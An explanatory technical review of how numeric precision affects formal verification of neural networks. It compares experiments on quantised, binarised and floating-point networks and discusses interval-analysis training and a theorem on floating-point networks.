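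Program analysis can also handle smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Sena and colleagues replace the function with a table of its values. They need 1,001 entries between −20 and 20 to keep the error below 0.01. In a fixed-point format the table can be exact, because an 8-bit number, for example, has only 256 possible values.

### What one more bit costs

Giacobbe and colleagues trained one classifier of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 10 outputs. They then rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits and checked its robustness on 300 test images. The attacker could change each pixel by 1 for the first 200 images and by 2 for the rest. Each check could take up to 16 hours.

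Every version has the same number of integer bits, so each added bit is fractional. The activation function caps each neuron at 7, which determines how many values a hidden neuron can take. The last two columns cover only the 244 images on which no method timed out.

| Bits | Values of a hidden neuron | Median time per image | Correctly classified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29 | 18 min | 73.4% | 69.7% |
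| 7 | 57 | 1 h 29 min | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 113 | 3 h 41 min | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 225 | 5 h 34 min | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 449 | 8 h 58 min | 95.5% | 91.4% |

Giacobbe and colleagues say that the running time roughly doubles with each bit. The average factor is about 2.3, but the median running time rises fivefold from 6 to 7 bits and by factors of only about 1.5 and 1.6 in the last two steps.

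This experiment isolates the effect of precision better than the others described here. It uses the same architecture, training run, images, solver, computer and time limit throughout. The input pixels always have 8 bits, so the number of possible attacks doesn't change. The extra time must therefore come from the arithmetic inside the network.

Even so, rounding the weights changes the function the network computes, which also changes how hard the queries are. The 6-bit network misclassifies 27% of the images before any attack. These images appear to be counted as not robust. If so, the unaltered image is already a counterexample, and the solver may find it quickly. This could explain part of the large jump from 6 to 7 bits.

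The encoding of sums also affected the running time. A neuron in the first layer adds 784 products, and the obvious formula adds them one at a time in a chain of 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum repeatedly into halves, which gives a tree 10 additions deep. At 6 bits, this cut the median time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes, about as much as removing two bits from the 8-bit network. With the chain, every query at 7 bits or more timed out.

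Such a reordering is safe in fixed-point arithmetic as long as nothing overflows, but a bit-exact verifier for floating-point code has to keep the order the device uses.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a more accurate convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. The median time was 3 hours 39 minutes at 6 bits, and every query timed out at 7 bits.

### Verdicts that change with the number of bits

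The same study compared the quantised networks with the original one, which the researchers verified with Reluplex, the tool for exact arithmetic. At 6 bits, 25% of the images were robust only in the original network, and 3.3% only in the quantised one. At 10 bits, each kind of disagreement occurred for one image out of 244.

The 25% overstates how often rounding makes an attack possible. If the robust share excludes misclassified images, at least 18 of the 25 percentage points come from images that the 6-bit network gets wrong without any attack, and an accuracy test would have revealed these errors.

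Robustness also didn't consistently increase or decrease with precision, much as in the earlier example with the weight 1/3. Some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10, and others were open to attack at 7 bits but robust at 8.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested whether attacks on the original network worked on the quantised versions. They report that 6% of these attacks failed at 7 bits and 20% at 10 bits, and conclude that higher precision requires more targeted attacks. But the percentages imply only one failure out of 17 attacks at 7 bits and four out of 20 at 10 bits, which is weak evidence for a trend.

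A fairness query gave a more regular result. For a network that predicts students' mathematics scores, the researchers calculated the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. It was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8 and 15 at both 9 and 10. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so the usual accuracy tests would not have shown the change.

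### Faster verification at the same precision

Henzinger and colleagues kept the precision at 6 bits and improved the encoding. Their network also has layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, but they trained it to account for the rounding. They compared their tool with Giacobbe and colleagues' method, running both on the solver Boolector with the same underlying program for solving Boolean formulas. The table shows how many queries each method solved for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

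| Attack radius | MNIST, earlier method | MNIST, new method | Fashion-MNIST, earlier method | Fashion-MNIST, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 76 of 87 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 | 7 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 1 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 | 0 of 44 | 18 of 44 |

On MNIST, the median time fell from 2,798 with the earlier method to 5 with the new one. The paper gives no unit, but it must be seconds, because the new method solved 318 queries in 7.9 hours, or about 90 seconds per query, and its reported mean is 90. The medians cover only solved queries. Most of the queries that the earlier method solved were at radius 1, while the new median includes many harder ones, so the improvement on the same queries would probably be even larger.

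The new method begins with an interval analysis, which computes a range for every neuron. A neuron in this network clamps its rounded sum between 0 and 63. If the sum always lies between 5 and 40, the clamp has no effect, so the formula can leave it out. If the sum is always negative, the output is always 0. One of the printed conditions has its upper and lower bounds swapped. As written, it would also remove the clamp for a sum that can range from −5 to 10, which would be wrong for the negative values.

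The ranges can also reduce the number of bits needed for each sum. The earlier method gives each sum enough bits for the worst case, about 23 for a neuron with 784 inputs. If the analysis shows that a sum stays between −100 and 200, 9 bits are enough.

The third simplification reuses multiplications. If a neuron's output x goes to one neuron with weight 3 and to another with weight 6, the formula can calculate 3x once and shift it left by one bit to get 6x. Low precision makes such reuse more common, since two random 8-bit weights are equal with a probability of about 0.4%, and equal weights are far rarer in float32.

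Henzinger and colleagues then switched off one part at a time on MNIST:

| Version | Queries solved, out of 391 | Total time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| No reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| No shortening of sums | 315 | 5.1 h |
| No removal of unused clamps | 88 | 83.2 h |
| No interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |

Almost all of the improvement comes from removing unused clamps. Shortening the sums added only three solved queries, so the number of bits in the formula's variables mattered much less than the number of cases the solver had to consider. Without removing clamps, the other two simplifications did worse than the earlier method, which solved 115 queries. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two simplifications create extra links between variables, which hinder the quick search that Boolector tries first.

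The experiment shows that the times from 2020 could have been much shorter, even with the same solver. It doesn't measure how an extra bit affects running time, because every network in it has 6 bits.

### The choice of solver and later work

The fastest solver also depends on the encoding. Giacobbe and colleagues tested four solvers, and only Boolector could handle the 6-bit network, while Yices timed out. Sena and colleagues found that Yices was the fastest of four solvers, sometimes 100 times faster than Boolector. Their networks were much smaller, with 7 and 14 hidden neurons, and used smooth activation functions and word lengths of 8, 16 and 32 bits. Running times from the two studies therefore can't be combined into one curve of time against precision.

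The experiments of 2020 and 2021 also don't show the limits of current tools. Researchers have since added an approach based on integer programming and extended the queries. For example, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers attackers who change a network's stored bits.

When an attacker can flip bits in a network's parameters, the number format determines how much each flip changes a parameter and how many flips are possible. In a signed 8-bit integer, flipping the last bit turns 3 into 2, but flipping the sign bit turns it into −125. The number of possible single-bit flips grows in proportion to the bit-width. The digit classifier of Henzinger and colleagues has 52,650 parameters, so if each takes 6 bits, the attacker can choose among 315,900 bits to flip.

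### Bit-exact verification of floating-point code

Floating-point arithmetic needs many more rounding steps than fixed-point arithmetic. In fixed-point form, the digit classifier with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons rounds once per neuron, or 106 times for each image. In floating-point form, each multiplication and each addition can round, for a total of up to about 105,000 roundings per image. Each addition also requires aligning the two numbers first.

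In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well general software verifiers work on floating-point neural network code. They wrote 912 queries as C programs, 450 of them safe and 462 with a violation. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

One of the functions is SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a cheap replacement for the sigmoid. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In float32 this fails just above 15:

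| x | 1 + x, exact | 1 + x in float32 | SoftSign in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

The second value of 1 + x lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up, so the denominator grows too much and the output falls slightly instead of rising.

Manino and colleagues wrote 115 such properties for mathematical and activation functions, and 29 of them fail in float32. They determined which ones fail by testing the functions on all 32-bit inputs, about 4.3 billion for a function of one variable.

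The experiments used eight tools from an annual software verification competition, in the versions and settings their developers submitted for 2024. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per query.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
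| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% wrongly, and left 86% unsolved. PeSCo declared an unsafe program safe in all ten of its wrong answers, while the other tools' wrong answers were all false alarms. Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, but they say they did not change it for the study.

Some of these failures come from missing library code rather than the difficulty of floating-point arithmetic. In 180 of the queries, the program calls functions such as the exponential from C's math library, whose code the verifier may not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied an implementation, nearly all of the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on these queries disappeared. But the extra code also made the queries longer, and the number of answers CBMC gave, right or wrong, fell from 169 to 57.

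The effect of the arithmetic is clearer in another group of 96 queries. Manino and colleagues built the networks for these queries from logical formulas, with a translation much like the one from 3SAT. ESBMC solved all the queries with 5 logical variables, four of those with 8 variables, and none with 13 or more. A formula with 13 variables has only 8,192 possible assignments, which a simple program can check almost instantly. But the network accepts any of about a billion float32 numbers between 0 and 1 for each variable. The solver has to rule out the values other than 0 and 1 through the network's arithmetic, and it could not finish within 15 minutes.

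A newer version of a tool does not always solve more queries. On the same benchmark, the 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 queries correctly but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

### The same queries in exact and floating-point arithmetic

Verifiers for exact arithmetic can handle some networks with more than a million neurons, while software verifiers reach their limit at a few hundred. These figures come from different networks, properties and kinds of tool. Manino and colleagues cite Henzinger and colleagues to suggest that verification may be fundamentally easier in exact arithmetic, but their 2021 hardness theorem doesn't apply to a fixed format such as float32.

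Giacobbe and colleagues used the same network in both arithmetics, but they compared only the answers of Reluplex and the bit-exact method, not their running times. Reluplex also failed on the convolutional network because of numerical instability.

Manino and colleagues translated 331 of their queries from a 2022 competition for neural network verifiers, which allows a closer comparison. The networks have between 64 and 512 neurons. Tools that treat the network as a function on the real numbers had already answered these queries. Of the eight software verifiers, only CBMC solved any of the translated queries, and it solved 80. The networks and properties are the same, but both the arithmetic and the tools differ. The real-number tools are specialised for neural networks, whereas the software verifiers have to accept any C program.

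When a query has a violation, an exact verifier can often find an input that shows it, and a single run of the float32 code can check that input. The competition tools had found violations in 208 queries, and Manino and colleagues ran the offending inputs through the float32 code. For all but two of these queries, at least one input was still a violation. A "safe" verdict has no equally quick check. For the 125 queries that the competition tools had declared safe, Manino and colleagues had to rely on the exact verdict, without a proof that it holds for the C code.

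## Can low precision make a network easier to verify?

NP-hardness means that some networks are hard to verify, but a designer can choose one that isn't. Low precision offers some choices that exact arithmetic does not. One-bit networks translate directly into Boolean formulas, for which fast solvers exist, and rounding is much easier to handle in interval analysis than in linear programming. In the experiments so far, however, much of the gain in verification speed came from how researchers trained the networks, and that training often made them less accurate.

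### Binarised networks as Boolean formulas

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses networks whose hidden neurons output 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or +1. Every hidden neuron becomes a condition that at least a certain number of statements are true. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 1. Since −x₂ equals (1 − x₂) − 1, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of the statements "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true.

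Standard solvers for Boolean formulas, called SAT solvers, accept only clauses joined by "and". Earlier researchers therefore translated each counting condition into clauses, which takes on the order of n · b extra variables and clauses for n inputs and a threshold of b. A neuron with 500 inputs and a threshold of 250 needs roughly 125,000 extra variables and clauses. Jia and Rinard instead changed the solver to track how many of each neuron's inputs are true and how many are false. In the example, if the neuron must output 1 and x₁ is false, the solver can immediately set x₂ to false and x₃ to true. This change made verification more than 100 times faster.

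The network first rounds each image pixel to a multiple of a step size, because pixels are not binary. For networks trained to resist attacks of size ε, Jia and Rinard suggest a step of 2ε. An attacker can then move each pixel between at most two values, so one Boolean variable per pixel is enough. With ε = 0.3 and pixels between 0 and 1, this leaves only three shades of grey.

One-bit weights were not enough to make verification fast. Earlier tools for binarised networks had coped with even smaller networks than tools for real-valued ones. On a larger digit classifier, even the new solver took 2,443 seconds per image on average, with a limit of one hour. Jia and Rinard made two changes to the training:

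- **Spreading out the zero weights:** Two small digit classifiers had similar shares of zero weights, 81% and 84%. In the first, few of the zeros were in the convolutional layers, and the mean solving time was 756 seconds. In the second, the zeros were spread evenly, and it was 0.002 seconds.
- **Lowering the thresholds:** If a neuron outputs 1 when at most three of its statements are true, four true statements are enough to settle its output. A training penalty cut the average threshold in the larger digit classifier from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same penalty reduced accuracy from 53.9% to 35.2%.

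### Speed and accuracy in 2020

Jia and Rinard compared their results with those of Xiao and colleagues, who had trained real-valued networks of the same architecture to be easy to verify. The table gives results for the smaller of the two architectures, and each cell lists the binarised network first.

| Data and attack size | Mean time per image | Correctly classified | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
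| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.016 s / 5.5 s | 97.4% / 98.7% | 89.3% / 94.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.015 s / 7.1 s | 94.3% / 97.3% | 66.4% / 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.027 s / 66 s | 46.6% / 61.1% | 26.1% / 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.033 s / 61 s | 37.8% / 40.5% | 18.9% / 20.3% |

Across both architectures, the binarised networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify than the real-valued ones. The times for the real-valued networks come from Xiao and colleagues' paper, so hardware differences may account for part of the gap. Much of the real-valued time also went into preparing the query. For the larger digit classifier at ε = 0.1, calculating the neurons' ranges and building the integer program took 157 seconds, and solving it took 0.27 seconds.

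Jia and Rinard describe the share of images proved robust as comparable in most cases, but on the smaller architecture it was 1 to 20 percentage points lower for the binarised networks than for the real-valued ones. On the larger architecture, the binarised networks had the higher share in two of four cases, 77.6% against 59.6% and 22.6% against 19.8%. In those two cases, the real-valued verifier ran out of time on 24.1% and 5.4% of images. If those images were all robust, the real-valued networks would have the higher share in both.

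Hidden neurons in a binarised network only add small whole numbers, so proofs about the network also need no margin for rounding error, as long as the device uses the same thresholds as the proof.

### What followed

In the same year, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, extended the verifier Marabou to networks that mix binarised and ordinary layers. But *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) still said that methods designed for binarised networks often scale poorly.

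Later work made the answers more trustworthy. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that handles counting conditions directly and writes a proof for a separate, formally verified program to check. Their benchmark contains 960 robustness queries, 125 of which have no violation. The solver settled all 125, and the checker confirmed 124. Another solver, RoundingSat, settled 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 within the time limit. The checking also exposed a bug in Yang and colleagues' solver.

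Yang and colleagues can also estimate how many inputs violate a property, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer when nearly every trained network has some violation. The estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability. They obtained certified estimates for 86% of their counting queries.

Logic gate networks go further and replace each neuron with a two-input Boolean gate. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to check fairness across all possible inputs, not just around one test example. Their fairness requirement compares two people and applies only if the network is confident enough about one of them. For each network, they searched for the lowest confidence level at which the requirement holds. The searches finished within eight hours, except for networks with more than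 100 gates per layer on a credit dataset. The problems were small, with 7 to 16 features per person, and the networks had three layers of at most 300 gates each.

Designers can also make verification easier without lowering precision. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) trains neurons to keep the same on or off state for all inputs near a training example, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

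### Training a network to suit interval analysis

Interval analysis needs no solver and takes about as long as running the network twice, but its bounds can be too wide. Consider a network with two hidden neurons and the output

y = 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. If x lies between −0.9 and 0.9, y lies between 0.1 and 1. Interval analysis gives each hidden neuron the range from 0 to 0.9 and subtracts both, so its lower bound for y is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. It ignores the fact that the two neurons are never on together, and so it can't prove that y is positive. Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem, because one neuron is then off in each half.

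In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) trained 8-bit networks whose interval bounds are usually tight enough for verification. Rounding down and clamping both preserve order, so interval analysis can apply them to the two ends of an interval. If a sum ranges from 37 to 75 and the neuron divides it by 16 and rounds down, the result ranges from 2 to 4. Interval analysis therefore handles the rounding step exactly, which a linear program cannot.

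During training, the network is penalized whenever the upper bound for a wrong class reaches the lower bound for the correct one. Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the penalty, but a rounded value has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Lechner and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding when they calculate the slope, but keep it when they compute the bounds. They also widen the attack gradually, from 0 to 4 units per pixel.

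The verifier starts with interval analysis. If that fails, it searches for a violation, and if it finds none, it halves the widest input range and repeats on each half. With finitely many inputs, this process must end, because a box that contains a single input gives exact bounds. In exact arithmetic, the splitting can continue forever. This guarantee of termination had little practical effect. With 20 seconds per image, splitting reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images at radius 4 only from 19.2% to 18.5%, so nearly all of the success came from the training.

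| Dataset | Correctly classified | Proved robust, radius 1 | Proved robust, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight penalty | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium weight penalty | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weak weight penalty | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The results on the first two datasets are strong, but the paper's comparison with earlier methods is unreliable. At radius 1, the paper seems to take the number of queries each earlier method solved in Henzinger and colleagues' experiment and report it as the percentage of images proved robust. For example, 44 solved queries out of 87 appear as 44%. The networks being compared also differ in size and precision.

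On CIFAR-10, the training produced networks that were accurate or provably robust, but not both. Lechner and colleagues trace this to the limited range of the number format. For example, a neuron may normally output 120, while its interval during training runs from −300 to 600. Clamping cuts this interval to 0 to 255. Small changes to the weights then no longer move either end, so they provide no information about how to narrow it. In this case, low precision makes it harder to train a verifiable network. Lechner and colleagues suggest using number ranges that adapt to the intervals. In 2025, *Compression Aware Certified Training* listed their method as the only earlier work combining quantisation with training for provable robustness.

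### Exact interval bounds in floating-point arithmetic

On CIFAR-10, the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy, while ordinary networks exceed 99%. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* and ask whether requiring a network to be verifiable by interval analysis limits the functions it can represent. They prove that floating-point networks have no such limit.

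The theorem applies to any function f whose inputs are real numbers between −1 and 1. For each such f, there is a floating-point network for which interval analysis of any box of inputs returns exactly the smallest and largest values of f in that box, after rounding f to the nearest floating-point number. The theorem covers standard formats such as float16 and float32 and correctly rounded versions of common activations, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The analysis must add terms in the same order as the network.

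Therefore, for any robust classifier, there is a floating-point network that gives the same answers on the chosen test inputs and that interval analysis can prove robust.

Earlier theorems for exact arithmetic covered only continuous functions and only approximated their bounds, though with an error as small as desired. A real-valued network has to match the target function at infinitely many points, and for some simple functions no such network gives exact interval bounds. A floating-point network has to match it at only finitely many inputs. No representable number lies between a floating-point number z and the next one up, so the network can output 0 for inputs up to z and 1 for all larger inputs.

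Lechner and colleagues had proved a similar result for quantised networks with one input, but they overstated the contrast with exact arithmetic. They say that no network with continuous activations can classify −2 and 2 as negative and 0 as positive while being robust at radius 1. But their definition of robustness covers only inputs at a distance of less than 1, so the network 1 − |x| succeeds. The difficulty is proving that network robust with interval analysis.

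Hwang and colleagues build their network from such steps. Suppose the rounded function takes the values 1, 3 and 2 at three neighbouring inputs a, b and c. The network adds three parts, which output 1 where the function is at least 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and 0 elsewhere. For the box containing b and c, the first two parts always output 1 and the third ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval for the sum runs from 2 to 3. This is exact because all the parts reach their lowest values at c and their highest at b. In the network for 1 − |x|, by contrast, the two neurons reached their highest values at opposite ends of the range.

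### How rounding replaces the activation function

The theorem even holds for the identity activation, which leaves every value unchanged. In exact arithmetic, a network with this activation can only compute a linear function plus a constant. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can create a step. Consider a float32 network that first adds 2^24 to its input and then subtracts it:

y = (x + 2^24) − 2^24.

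Numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so for x between 0 and 2, the first addition rounds to 2^24 if x is at most 1 and to 2^24 + 2 otherwise. The output y is therefore either 0 or 2. A verifier for exact arithmetic would treat the same network as y = x.

Hwang and colleagues extend this idea to computer programs. They prove that a fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no branches or loops, can reproduce any program that always halts and turns finite floating-point numbers into finite or infinite ones.

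### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, and the one constructed in the proof is far too large to build. To keep the bounds exact, that network uses a separate subnetwork for every box inside each set of inputs where the function reaches a given value. Float32 has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, which form about 2.3 × 10^18 intervals, so an image with 784 pixels has about (2.3 × 10^18)^784 boxes. Smaller networks may exist for useful functions, but the theorem does not show how to find them.

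The theorem also provides no training method. The construction needs the value of f at every representable input, while training uses only a limited set of examples. The theorem rules out one explanation for the low accuracy of provably robust networks, but it doesn't show how to improve that accuracy.

An equivalent network with exact interval bounds exists for an already trained network, but this does not make the original easier to verify. The construction requires running the original on every input, which already answers the verification query. A polynomial-time conversion that works for all networks is unlikely to exist, because interval analysis also takes polynomial time and the two together would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.
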